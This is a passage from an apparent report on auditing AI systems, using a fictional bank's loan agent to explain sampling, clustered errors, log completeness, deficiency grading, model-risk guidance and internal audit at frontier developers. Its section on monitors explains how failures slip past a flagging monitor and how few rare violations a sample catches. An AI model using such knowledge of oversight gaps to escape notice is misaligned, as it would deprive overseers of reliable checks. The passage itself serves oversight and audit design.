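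Even if all 59 cases in the sample are right, the upper bound on the error rate is 5%, which allows for about 100 wrong approvals in the year. At an average loss of $15,000 each, they would cost $1.5 million, against a tolerance of $600,000. A sample of 59 is usual for an important control in a financial audit, but it is too small for this one. The tolerance allows 40 wrong approvals, or 2%, so the auditor needs 149 cases with no errors.

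But even a good agent would usually fail that test. If only 20 of the 2,000 approvals were wrong, half the tolerated number, a sample of 149 would contain no wrong approvals only about one time in five. The auditor could instead test 800 approvals and accept up to ten wrong ones. This gives the same protection against a bad agent and would pass the good one nearly nine times in ten, but it would take 400 hours at half an hour per file. The bank may still prefer to pay for the larger test rather than explain to its board why an agent well within tolerance failed its audit.

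A failed test does not prove that losses exceed the tolerance. One wrong approval in 149 gives an estimated rate of 0.7%, well below 2%, but the upper bound is above 2%. The evidence is therefore insufficient, and the auditor can test more cases under the planned rule. The PCAOB notes that showing a control does not work usually takes less evidence than showing that it does. Four wrong approvals in a sample of 59 would be enough here, since an agent with a true error rate of 2% would produce at least four only about 3% of the time.

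### When one test is not enough

In ordinary software, a programmed control runs the same way every time, so auditors often test it only once, which may be enough if nobody has changed the program. Open Exam Prep's *4.2 Internal Control Design and Operating Effectiveness*, a study guide for auditors, calls this the "test of one". The PCAOB allows a related method, benchmarking, in which the auditor tests an automated control once and in later years checks mainly that it has not changed. Benchmarking depends on good controls over who can alter the program and on the integrity of any tables the program uses.

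The auditor can test the bank's $50,000 payment block this way by trying one payment just below the limit and one just above it, then confirming that nobody has changed the code or the stored limit. Even such simple controls can fail when the business changes. The PCAOB gives the example of a control that works only as long as a file contains no negative amounts.

A single test is not enough for the loan agent, because its output can vary even when its code does not. Automated safeguards around a model can vary too. Claude's training data stops at a certain date, so Anthropic tested whether it would search the web when users asked about elections. AI Productivity reports that the search ran on between 92% and 95% of the questions. An auditor who tried one question would probably have seen the search run and could have wrongly concluded that it always does. For the loan agent, the auditor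 should run some of the same applications several times. If the agent approves a café's application on eight attempts out of ten, the bank has a problem that a single run would not reveal.

A new version of the model is in effect a new control, so clean results for the old version are weak evidence about the new one. If the developer updates the loan agent's model halfway through the year, a clean sample of 149 spread evenly over the two versions contains only about 75 cases from the new one. That is enough to support a failure rate of no more than about 4% for the new version, twice what the bank can tolerate. To support 2% for each version separately, the auditor needs 149 clean cases from each. Changes to the agent's prompt or to the software that feeds it documents can have the same effect as a model update.

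Testers do not always get warning of such changes. While States United, a US group that works on elections, was studying AI answers to voters' questions, Google replaced some of its written summaries with lists of links. States United's *AI and Elections* dates the change to around 2 February 2026 and says it varied by topic. A single error rate for the whole study would therefore combine results from two different products. The bank can reduce this problem by keeping to a specific version of the model and recording the date of each change.

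The bank's auditor also needs evidence on the developer's controls, which the bank cannot see directly. The PCAOB addresses a similar problem when a company uses an outside firm to process its accounts. The company's auditor may use a report from the outside firm's auditor, but a report that describes controls without testing them is no evidence that they worked. The company's auditor also has to check which controls customers are supposed to run themselves and what period the report covers, because tests that ended in March provide little evidence about a model released in June.

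### Errors that come in groups

The sampling formula assumes that errors are independent, but an AI model tends to repeat a mistake wherever it meets the same conditions. In October 2026 a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been fabricating survey data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026), from Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit that monitored chatbots before the midterm elections, describes how the false polls had reached AI answers about 15 races. The errors in those answers shared a source, and a tester who sampled only other races would have found none of them.

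A standard adjustment shows how much clustering weakens a sample. If cases come in groups of m, and ρ measures how alike results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose the auditor's 149 approvals involve statements from about 30 banks, with five approvals for each bank, and ρ is 0.3. The effective sample size is 149 / 2.2, or about 68, so finding no errors supports an upper limit of 4.3% on the error rate instead of 2%. The auditor rarely knows ρ and has to estimate it from past errors or try several values. Anthropic's test of web search used over 200 prompts with three variations of each, for more than 600 questions. If the wording made no difference, the effective sample size would be little more than 200.

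Random sampling can also miss a small group. If 20 of the 2,000 approvals rely on one unusual statement format, a random sample of 59 will include none of them more than half the time. It is better to list the formats, types of business and branches where the agent might behave differently, and test some cases from each. The cause of an error matters as much as the number of errors. If the agent misread a format, the auditor needs to check every loan with that format, but if an officer deliberately bypassed a control, the auditor needs to look for other bypasses.

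### What a monitor misses

Many AI systems have a monitor, often another model, that flags suspicious outputs for a person to review. An auditor who examines only the flagged cases can learn how many alarms were false, but nothing about the failures that the monitor missed.

Suppose a monitor flags 100 of the loan agent's 2,000 approvals, and reviewers find that 30 of them were wrong. The auditor checks a random 190 of the 1,900 unflagged approvals and finds two more wrong. This suggests that the monitor missed about 20 errors in all, so it caught 30 out of 50, or 60%. The estimate is imprecise. At the 95% upper bound, the monitor would have missed 62 errors and caught only about a third of the total. A bank that looked only at the 30 caught errors might have thought the monitor was working well.

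Even this method does not work for very rare failures. In its October analysis of 250,000 conversations, Anthropic found requests that broke its election policies in about 0.002% of them, or roughly five conversations. A random sample of a few hundred unflagged conversations would almost certainly contain no violations, whatever share of them the monitor had missed. The auditor can instead plant known violations and measure what share the monitor catches, but the result covers only the kinds of violation the auditor thought of. Adversarial testing, in which experts try to defeat a safeguard, covers more kinds.

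### Complete logs

An AI system usually records far more than a human officer does, so checking every case may be cheaper than sampling. In a few minutes, software can check all 2,000 approvals against the $50,000 limit, the list of permitted businesses and the two-year rule for accounts. This removes the uncertainty of sampling, provided the log is complete.

The auditor tests completeness by starting from a record the agent does not control and tracing each entry to the agent's log. If the bank's payment records show 2,000 loans from the agent and its log contains 1,988, then 12 loans have no record in the log. Unless the auditor can check those loans in some other way, they count as deviations and take up 12 of the 40 wrong approvals that the tolerance allows. The auditor should also find out whether the missing approvals have something in common, because 12 lost in one afternoon's outage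 are less worrying than 12 from the same branch.

Even with a complete log, an auditor can overlook errors. The PCAOB warns that an auditor may examine every item and still miss a misstatement, because the procedure was unsuitable or the auditor did not see what was wrong. This is a particular danger if the auditor uses an AI model to reread all the applications, because a model that is the same as the agent's, or similar to it, may misread the same statements. To estimate the model's error rate, the auditor could have a person check a random sample of its verdicts, including cases it passed.

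### Which version did the auditor test?

People can reach the same model through a website, a phone app, a search engine or another company's software, and the safeguards may differ. In 2026, researchers working for Innovating for the Public Good put common voter questions, taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions, to seven chatbots and AI search tools. By late October they had gathered 151,872 answers about 63 close races. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. About 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

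An auditor cannot tell from these figures alone which version of each product the testers reached. Developers such as Anthropic also let other companies' software call the model through a developer interface, which may lack safeguards built into the consumer app.

Claude, for example, depends on web search being enabled for recent information. AI Productivity also describes election banners that send users to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting resource, but a banner in an app does not reach people who use the model through other software. An auditor would therefore want to know how many answers the testers collected through each interface, whether they asked the same questions on the same days, and whether search was on. Asking matched questions through the app and through other software would show how much the error rate depends on the interface.

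In 2024, Meta objected on similar grounds to a test in which five models all failed to some degree on basic questions about voting. It called the findings meaningless because the test did not mirror the way people ordinarily use a chatbot (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI had pledged that year to send users with election questions to CanIVote.org, but Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* found no reference to the site in any of the GPT-4 answers it collected. An outsider could not tell from the answers alone whether that safeguard had failed or existed only in another version of the product.

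Auditors can avoid much of this by agreeing on the list of channels before they start, then treating each as a separate population. Subscription tier, location, language and previous conversations matter as well as the interface, according to *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* from NewsGuard, a company that tests chatbots for false claims. In Gardner's results, 32% of Spanish voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Four channels in two languages make eight combinations, and 149 clean cases for each would come to 1,192. Few auditors can test that many cases for every control, so they have to put most of their effort where use is heaviest or an error would do the most harm.

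Testing a control in many places can reveal failures even when there are few tests in each place. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (*Washington Post*, 2026), Schaul and Duncan tested six chatbots on addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 guides. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate seat that was not up for election, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. OpenAI and Anthropic both had partnerships to supply their chatbots with reliable election information. An auditor who inspected only the partnership agreements would have evidence about how that safeguard was designed, but not about how it operated.

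The bank's loan agent calls its model through a developer interface, which is a separate channel from the developer's consumer app, so safeguards that exist only in the app don't protect the bank. The bank's auditor has to test the model with the bank's own prompt, documents and software.

### Grading what the auditor finds

After testing, the auditor grades each deficiency by how likely the controls are to fail and how much harm could result. The most serious of the PCAOB's three grades is a material weakness, which means there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will not prevent or detect a material error in the accounts in time. A significant deficiency is less severe but deserves the attention of those who oversee the company's reporting. Anything less severe than that is graded as a deficiency. An auditor who finds even one material weakness cannot conclude that the company's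 controls are effective.

AI audits have no equally settled scale. The bank could treat a reasonable possibility of losses above $600,000 as its equivalent of a material error, and set a separate test for harm to borrowers. Its auditor might then grade three findings like this:

| Finding | Likely grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two loan officers did not record which documents they read; on re-performance, both decisions were right | Deficiency | The record was poor, but the auditor found no wrong approvals and the cases were few |
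| Two lending managers can change the referral threshold without review; neither has done so | At least a significant deficiency | Many loans are exposed, and the managers gain from higher volume |
| The agent does not refer errors it is confident about, and an estimated 3% of approvals are wrong | Material weakness, unless another control makes up for it | Expected losses are $900,000 on 2,000 approvals |

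Auditors can grade findings as more serious in combination than they would separately. Poor records from loan officers are a small problem on their own, but if managers can also lower the threshold, nobody may be able to work out later which loans were not reviewed. The PCAOB requires auditors to consider deficiencies together as well as individually. It also treats fraud by senior management as a sign of material weakness, even when the amount is small, because managers who are willing to bypass one control can probably bypass others.

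A compensating control can lower the grade if it would catch the errors that the failed control lets through. The PCAOB says it must work with enough precision to prevent or detect a material error. Suppose loan officers check every loan above $30,000 before payment, these loans account for 40% of the losses from wrong approvals, and officers catch 90% of the wrong ones. Expected losses then fall to

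$900,000 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.9) = $576,000

which is just within the tolerance. If officers catch only 80%, losses are $612,000, and the weakness remains material.

The auditor therefore has to test the compensating control as thoroughly as the one it replaces. If officers caught all of 29 planted errors, the result would support a catch rate of about 90%. They would need to work from the original bank statements, since an officer who relies on the agent's summary would probably miss the same errors as the agent. A monthly recheck by risk staff would not compensate in the same way, because the bank would already have paid out the loans. It could still limit the damage by revealing a problem before it continued for many more months, but the auditor would have to calculate how much the bank could lose in one month.

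## The case for internal audit of the whole risk process

Internal auditors work inside the organisation all year, may look into any part of it, and report to the board. Supporters of internal audit think this makes them especially well suited to auditing model risk, because controls on a model often fail where one team's work depends on another's. At the fictional bank, validators know the loan agent's error rate, branch staff know which businesses they send to it, and engineers know who can change its settings. Branch staff might record property developers as building trades while validators keep testing a sample that contains no property developers. Neither team can see the problem in its own records, but an internal auditor can find it by comparing the two sets.

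On this view, the auditor judges whether the bank's risk management works and leaves the testing of models to the validators. An auditor who repeated the validators' tests on the same past applications would probably miss whatever they missed, and the bank would have paid twice for the same work. The auditor can more usefully ask why the validators chose those applications and whether they could have stopped the launch if the results had been bad. Under the 2011 US guidance, which the FDIC later adopted, internal audit evaluates whether model risk management is "comprehensive, rigorous, and effective", for individual models and for all of them together.

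Reviewing models together matters because they can fail at the same time. Suppose the loan agent and the bank's fraud checker run on the same developer's model. Each might pass its own validation, but one bad update could make the agent accept forged accounts and the checker miss them. Validators who review one model at a time have little reason to look for this.

### The audit tasks in the 2011 guidance

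The FDIC's text breaks the job into specific tasks. The IIA's *Auditing Model Risk Management*, a March 2018 guide for auditors in banks and insurers, adds detailed test steps for most of them.

Internal audit has to verify that acceptable policies are in place and that model owners and control staff follow them. The IIA suggests that auditors check the policies by obtaining the latest annual approval and reading board minutes for signs that directors take an active part. To verify that people follow the policies, auditors have to examine actual cases. For example, they might take 20 recent applications from property developers, whom the loan agent is not allowed to serve, and check where each one went.

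To test whether validation was timely, the auditor compares the date each version of a model began making decisions with the date validators approved it. Suppose an updated version of the loan agent went live on 1 June and validators approved it on 27 July. At 40 approvals a week, the unvalidated version approved about 320 loans. The FDIC also wants auditors to check whether other controls made up for weaknesses in validation, so the auditor should ask whether anyone tightened the agent's limits during those eight weeks. If loan officers checked every approval before payment, the delay was a much smaller failing.

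The model inventory has to be accurate and complete. An auditor can test accuracy by comparing entries with the models they describe, but has to start outside the inventory to find what is missing from it. Suppose the inventory lists 80 models. From suppliers' invoices and network traffic, the auditor independently finds 50 models in use, of which 40 are in the inventory. If the inventory covers the same 80% of all the bank's models, the total is

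80 / 0.8 = 100 models

The two lists together contain 90 models, so about ten are on neither. The true number is probably higher, because a tool that a branch acquired quietly is hard to find by either method.

The FDIC asks internal audit to evaluate how the bank sets and monitors limits on model use. To evaluate the loan agent's yearly cap of 2,000, the auditor would want the calculation behind it, the validators' sample, the approval and the weekly counts. The auditor would also compare the date the count reached the warning level of 1,640 with the date of the risk committee's next meeting. If the committee met only after the agent had reached its cap, the warning came too late for the committee to act on it.

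Internal audit determines whether the bank has clearly documented its procedures for updates and tests whether staff follow them. Under the IIA's guide, auditors confirm that the code in use is the code that validators tested. For an AI agent, this check also has to cover the prompt, the referral threshold and the version of the developer's model. The auditor should pick changes from the system's log and look for the approval of each one, because starting from the approvals would miss any change made without a request for permission.

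Model owners and control staff also have to meet documentation standards, including those for risk reports. The FDIC wants documents detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates and what its limits are. An auditor can test this by giving the loan agent's file to a competent colleague who has never seen the agent, then asking the colleague when the agent refers a case to a loan officer. The auditor can check the risk reports by recalculating a few figures from the original records.

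Checking the reliability of data, and of the systems that supply it, is a separate task. The IIA suggests tracing one set of imported data back to its source, and asking a user to enter wrong information to see whether the system detects the error. At the bank, the auditor might compare the deposits on a café's original statements with the turnover figure the agent used, then upload a statement from the wrong year.

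Judging the validators is the most delicate task. The FDIC wants internal audit to evaluate their objectivity, competence and standing in the organisation, and to review outside validators as rigorously as employees. Training records and past work are evidence of competence. For objectivity, the IIA says a validator's raises, bonuses and promotions should not depend on the model. Standing is harder to document, but the auditor can look at what happened after validators objected to a model. If they have reviewed 30 models in three years without one serious objection, the models may be excellent, or the validators may have learned to keep quiet. The auditor can compare draft validation reports with the final versions to see whether criticisms were removed, and interviews might establish who asked for the removal.

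A bank could do well on all these tasks and still have an inaccurate loan agent. Competent, independent validators can all miss the same problem, and good records of their work would not reveal it. The IIA's guide partly allows for this, because its checklist has internal auditors perform a model's calculations independently, even though it says they are not accountable for repeating model risk work. The loan agent has no formula to recalculate, so the nearest equivalent is for the auditor to decide a sample of applications using the original documents. An audit of the process needs at least some checking of this kind, because otherwise it can end up examining only paperwork.

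### The shorter text of 2026

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the other US bank regulators replaced this list with two sentences, which apply only if internal audit is "part of the banking organization's model risk management practices". Auditors would judge whether the bank's practices are "rigorous and effective" and whether it implements its policies accordingly. As before, they would not normally repeat the work of developers or validators.

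The largest change is the condition, which allows for a bank whose internal auditors do not examine model risk. The 2011 text assumed that they would. The new passage also drops the word "comprehensive", which gave auditors a reason to look for models missing from the inventory, since a bank can manage its listed models rigorously and not know about the others. The passage no longer mentions reports to the board, or the skills and stature that auditors need.

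An auditor can still do everything on the old list, because it is hard to judge whether practices are effective without looking at limits, data and updates. The shorter text also spares a bank with a few simple models tasks from which it would learn little. But an auditor who wants to spend three weeks looking for unlisted models must now persuade managers that the work is worthwhile, and the managers may prefer not to know about those models.

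The new text also says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This is partly reasonable, since a separate department can do poor work, but it makes it harder for an auditor to object when validators report to the head of lending. The auditor would have to find a review that suffered as a result, and a validator who softened a report to please a manager is unlikely to have written that down. The 2026 text still says that people who challenge models need enough independence to stay objective.

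A board can restore most of what the regulators removed by writing the 2011 tasks into the bank's own policy. Internal auditors would then have criteria to work from, and their remaining role includes checking that the bank implements its policies. For the loan agent, the bank would have to write such a policy anyway, because the 2026 guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. This works only if the board wants a demanding policy. If the policy requires little, full compliance with it is weak evidence that the bank is safe.

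### Professional standards

The internal audit profession has its own rules, the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards*, which do not depend on bank regulators. The current version dates from 2024. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the parts that matter most for AI. Auditors must base the audit plan on a risk assessment done at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends a review at least every quarter. They should have unrestricted access to the data, records, systems and people they need. If they lack the evidence for reasonable assurance, the ordinary level of confidence in an audit report, they may give only limited assurance and should explain how the gaps affect their conclusions.

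The last rule gives auditors some protection against managers who withhold records. If the loan agent's developer refuses to show the bank's auditors its test results, the auditors can still report on the bank's own controls, but they should tell the board that they have little evidence about the developer's controls. The board can then decide whether to press the developer, restrict the agent or accept the uncertainty.

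The IIA's guide to model risk predates these standards and relies heavily on US guidance that regulators have since withdrawn. Some of its steps, such as looking for locked cells, suit spreadsheets better than AI agents, but its advice on risk ratings is still useful. Banks often use these ratings to decide how closely to examine each model, so auditors should rate a sample of models themselves, using management's own criteria, to check that nobody has deliberately underrated a model to avoid scrutiny.

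The lending department might rate the loan agent as low risk because no single loan exceeds $50,000. But at 2,000 approvals a year, the agent could lend up to $100 million a year, which would probably put it in a higher risk category. Another question in the guide is whether anyone has assessed the combined risk when there are many low-rated models. Fifty small models that all use the same customer data could do more damage together than one large model.

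### Britain, Canada and Singapore

The US has shortened its guidance on models, while regulators elsewhere have kept or extended theirs. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) applies to UK banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA publishes policy statement PS6/23 model risk management principles for banks* (2023) lists the supporting principles, one of which concerns reports to the audit committee on how effective model risk management is for financial reporting. This board committee usually oversees internal audit, so the internal auditors' tests are an obvious source for such reports. SS1/23 took effect on 17 May 2024, according to Deloitte's *Model risk management*, which argues that boards have never needed internal audit's assurance on model risk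 more. Deloitte sells internal audit services and so has an interest in that conclusion, though the argument may still be right.

In Canada, OSFI's new Guideline E-23 takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers insurers and trust companies as well as banks. It will replace a 2017 guideline for deposit-taking institutions (Austin and Ariganello, 2026, *New E-23 Model Risk Management Guidelines*), so an insurer's auditors may have more to prepare than a bank's. They could compare their company's practices with the new text before then, because a large insurer needs months to build an inventory of all its models.

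Singapore's guidelines have the widest scope of the three. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank, issued them on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all AI technologies. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that MAS expects clear accountability for AI risks, management of those risks throughout a system's life, and attention to third-party AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the requirements on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and capabilities from 7 October 2028. An internal auditor who tests life-cycle controls in early 2028 would therefore be measuring readiness, and should not report gaps as non-compliance. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s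 financial sector* (Tan, 2026) adds that MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for agentic AI.

*Good practices for AI model risk management* (2025), the law firm Clifford Chance's account of an earlier MAS review, says audit staff at some banks in Singapore typically attend the forums that coordinate AI oversight across departments. This helps them plan because they hear about new systems early. But auditors should attend without taking part in the decisions, because an auditor who votes to approve a system cannot credibly judge that approval later.

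### Internal audit at frontier developers

Banks built their internal audit departments over decades. Gomez and colleagues, writing for the London group Arcadia Impact, examine how a frontier developer could set one up. One reason is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which many developers have signed. Signatories must assign responsibility for assessing whether they manage the most serious risks adequately, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but the code does not say who should do the assessment. The researchers found that, as of December 2025, outside experts tested particular capabilities and safeguards and certification bodies checked security, but they found little evidence of assurance over company-wide governance.

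The paper divides the possible scope into three levels:

| Level | What the auditor examines | How quickly findings go out of date | What the auditor cannot learn at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous capabilities; filters on harmful outputs | Quickly, as models and methods of attack change | Whether an intruder could steal the model |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring, incident response | More slowly | How often attacks get past the model's own safeguards |
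| Governance | Who may approve a release; how the board oversees it | Slowest | Whether the technical controls work |

Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists and can delay a release. Governance audits are cheap and cause little disruption. The paper illustrates their weakness with the 2017 data breach at the credit bureau Equifax, which had risk registers and written policies but had not fixed a known software flaw. Gomez and colleagues think combining audits at different levels gives the most resilience, at a higher total cost.

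Some of the proposed tests are simple. An auditor can compare the cryptographic fingerprint of the model that passed the safety tests with that of the model the company released. If the two differ, the company tested a different model from the one it released. An auditor can also check whether the safety framework has ever led the company to stop or change a release. If it hasn't, the company may never have come close to its danger thresholds, or the framework may have no influence on decisions. Board minutes and interviews would help the auditor determine which explanation is right.

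A developer can staff its internal audit with employees, an outside firm or a mixture of the two. Employees know the company and can work on sensitive material without taking it outside, though outsiders may suspect them of "marking one's own homework". An outside firm can start quickly and brings established methods, but the developer has to share more secrets with it, and the firm may also want to sell the developer consultancy. The paper finds that a permanent head of audit who brings in specialists for particular jobs gives the most flexibility. It cites the British bank Monzo, which moved between 2018 and 2024 from fully outsourced audit to a mixture and then to a largely in-house team. A young AI company could follow the same path, although Monzo did not have to protect anything as dangerous as a frontier model from theft.

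Ordinary audit practice is least suited to frontier AI in how often audits take place. Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. The paper puts the interval between major frontier releases at roughly 110 days, so an annual audit of a model's safeguards would take place about once every 3.3 releases. A rapid review, which gives limited assurance in six to eight weeks, would take up 40% to 50% of that interval. It could be useful before the next release, but only if the auditors started promptly.

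More frequent audits also take more time from the people being audited, who have to find documents and sit through interviews. The paper's sample plan allots 100 days of audit work to tests of cyber capabilities, 100 to output filters and 80 to incident response, so doing all three every quarter would take 1,120 days a year instead of 280. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest keeping annual audits for governance and stable systems, adding reviews after incidents or unexpected gains in capability, and using software to check some controls continuously. The software also needs checking, because a faulty automated test could report for months that a broken control was working.

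How much any of these audits can establish depends on what the auditor can access. An auditor who sees only organisation charts and policies learns what the company intends. Procedures and system documents let the auditor judge how controls are designed, but judging how they operate requires incident records and interviews. Sharing technical material, such as logs and the model itself, carries the greatest security risk, but auditors can say little about the model without it. The paper suggests having auditors work in sealed computer environments from which they cannot copy anything, and limiting access by role, time or number of queries. OpenAI used limits of this kind when it let Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, read the internal reasoning of two of its models.

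Access is also the best argument for internal audit at these companies. An employee already works within the company's security controls, so the company can show an internal auditor more than an outside one, at less risk. Outsiders may still doubt the employee's independence. The paper supports its case with examples from other industries and from outside reviews of AI developers. Its ratings of cost and friction are judgements, not measurements. The paper gives developers a sensible plan, but no evidence yet of how an internal audit department would behave when a bad finding threatened a major release.

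### Whether internal auditors have the skill

Critics doubt that internal auditors understand AI well enough to audit it. Gomez and colleagues partly agree. They say that few people have both audit and technical expertise, and that internal audit teams often lack the digital skills for continuous auditing. The 2011 guidance, in the text the FDIC adopted, called for auditors to have sufficient expertise in modelling concepts and in how particular business lines use models, but did not specify how much was sufficient.

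An audit can look thorough and still fail because the auditor lacks technical skill. Suppose the validators report that the loan agent agreed with experienced loan officers on 98% of 400 past applications. An auditor without technical training can confirm that the validators were independent, finished on time and counted correctly. A specialist would also ask whether the bank had used the same 400 applications to refine the agent's prompt. If it had, the 98% would be weak evidence of how the agent will handle new applicants, and the audit's main conclusion could be wrong even though every other check was sound.

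Many of the other tasks need less specialised knowledge. Finding an unlisted model, or discovering that a lending manager can change the referral threshold, mostly takes persistence and access to records. The IIA requires the audit team as a whole to have the necessary skills, but does not expect every member to be an expert in model risk. It would assign auditors with deep knowledge of the business and modelling to the validation work, and less experienced staff to areas such as governance.

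If the audit team lacks knowledge, the IIA suggests training. If the gap is too wide or there is too little time, it says the bank should carry out the audit jointly with outside specialists. The head of internal audit remains responsible for the conclusions, so the bank's staff have to check the specialists' work. They can review the working papers, repeat some calculations or ask another expert whether the conclusions are reasonable. The FDIC also wants someone inside the bank who can understand and evaluate outside work, and a contingency plan in case the outside firm becomes unavailable or does a poor job.

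The bank's auditors therefore need less technical knowledge when they use outside specialists, but they still need some. Someone on the staff has to know enough to ask about the reused applications, or at least to notice that the specialist never mentioned them.

A frontier developer has many technical experts and may want to lend some of them to internal audit. Gomez and colleagues warn that these people could judge controls they recently helped to design, and recommend a cooling-off period. But if the period is long, an engineer's knowledge of the company's systems goes out of date. One solution is to borrow engineers from teams that had no part in the control under audit. A small company may not have such a team, and would have to hire someone from outside for that part of the work.

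## The case for outside assurance against published criteria

Internal auditors report to the board, so people outside the bank seldom see what they find. An investor who funds the loan agent's lending has to take the bank's word that the agent stays within its limits. Accountants and standards bodies address this by having an independent practitioner test the bank's statement against published criteria and sign a conclusion. Readers still have to trust the practitioner and the criteria, but they no longer depend on the bank alone.

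Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* argues that certified public accountants (CPAs) suit this work because of their independence rules and strict licensing. The profession also stands to gain from this work. A report quoted in Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* urges CPAs to help shape the criteria for AI assurance, a service their own firms would sell.

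*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the main international standard for accountants who give assurance on matters other than past financial results. An engagement has at least three parties: the organisation responsible for the subject, the practitioner, and the intended users of the report. For the loan agent, these might be the bank, an accounting firm and the bank's investors. The firm may use the work of the bank's internal auditors, but only after evaluating their competence and objectivity.

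### What makes criteria suitable

Under ISAE 3000, suitable criteria have five characteristics. The table applies them to two possible limits on the loan agent.

| Characteristic | "Use the agent responsibly" | "The agent approves no more than 2,000 loans a year" |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant: the result helps readers decide | Doubtful, because readers cannot tell what a pass means | Yes, for readers concerned about the bank's losses |
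| Complete: nothing is missing that could change their decision | Impossible to judge | No; it omits the error rate and harm to borrowers |
| Reliable: different practitioners reach similar results | No | Yes, once the bank defines "approves" |
| Neutral: free from bias | No; the bank can interpret it to suit itself | Depends on how the bank chose the number |
| Understandable | Only on the surface | Yes |

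The IAASB says that vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria. Suppose a bank's rule is "use responsibly", and two auditors visit a branch where loan officers spend four minutes on each doubtful case. One auditor considers this irresponsible, the other thinks it is enough for a small loan, and the rule doesn't settle who is right. If the bank instead required officers to open the original bank statements before deciding a doubtful case, both auditors could check the system's log and would probably agree.

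The cap of 2,000 is much better, but it still needs a definition of which loans count. If a borrower never collects an approved loan, one auditor might count it and another might not, and in a busy year this could decide whether the bank had kept to its cap. Neutrality is harder to secure, because a bank that expects to make 2,500 loans could set the cap at 4,000 and pass every year. The IAASB considers it a good sign if the intended users chose or helped to choose the criteria.

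The cap is incomplete on its own, so investors would also need criteria for the error rate and the permitted types of business. Even then, the result would depend on the measure chosen. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases. Similarly, the bank could measure the agent's accuracy by how often it agrees with loan officers or by how many borrowers repay.

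Practitioners may presume that criteria are suitable if they are relevant to what readers need to know and come from law or from a recognised expert body that follows an open process. Criteria the bank wrote for itself need more scrutiny. If the criteria serve a special purpose, practitioners have to warn readers in the report that the results may not suit other purposes.

Readers must also have access to the criteria, though that access is not always free. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sells its standards, so a shopkeeper who wants to know what the bank's ISO certificate means may have to buy the text.

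### Levels of assurance

ISAE 3000 allows two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and states the conclusion positively, for example, that the agent stayed within its limits in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material error.

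A limited engagement on the loan agent might consist of interviews with risk staff, a comparison of monthly approvals and referrals, and a check of 20 loan files. The comparison could reveal that referrals had stopped in March. But even if all 20 files were right, the true error rate could be almost 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, seven times what the bank tolerates. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner would need a much larger sample.

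Limited assurance can range from barely useful to just short of reasonable assurance, and the IAASB says practitioners cannot ordinarily quantify it. The assurance report therefore has to summarise the work done and state that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement. The bank cannot switch to limited assurance partway through an engagement merely because the evidence for reasonable assurance is missing.

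### Qualified and adverse opinions

Suppose the bank states that the agent kept to all its limits last year and that no more than 2% of its approvals were wrong. After a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner could reach one of four conclusions:

| Conclusion | When the practitioner gives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | The evidence supports the statement in all material respects | The sample supports a rate of 2% or less, and there were no breaches |
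| Qualified | The statement holds "except for" a material problem with contained effects | One branch sent 30 property developers to the agent under the wrong code |
| Adverse | The statement is materially wrong, and the effects are pervasive | The agent misread several banks' statements all year, and about 6% of approvals were wrong |
| Disclaimer | Evidence is missing, and the possible effects are pervasive | The bank deleted five months of records and cannot rebuild them |

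A qualified opinion can still be useful. An investor who learns from it that one branch of a bank broke the rules can ask what the bank did about it and rely on the rest of the statement.

An unmodified opinion also needs careful reading. If the bank's own statement properly describes the failure, the terms of some engagements require the practitioner to give an unmodified opinion on that statement and add a paragraph drawing attention to the admission. A reader who looks only at the opinion could wrongly take it as good news about the agent.

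### SOC 2 reports

In the United States, companies that handle other companies' data often give customers a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, CPAs have performed the examinations for these reports since 2011, for companies such as cloud providers and payroll processors. The bank would probably ask the developer of the loan agent's underlying model for a SOC 2 report.

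Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* explains that a type 1 SOC 2 report covers the design and implementation of controls at a specified date, while a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. Suppose the developer requires two engineers to approve every change to its model. The bank would learn from a type 1 report dated 30 June that the rule was in place that day. For a type 2 report on January to June, the CPA would also test changes made during those six months, and might find some that only one engineer had approved.

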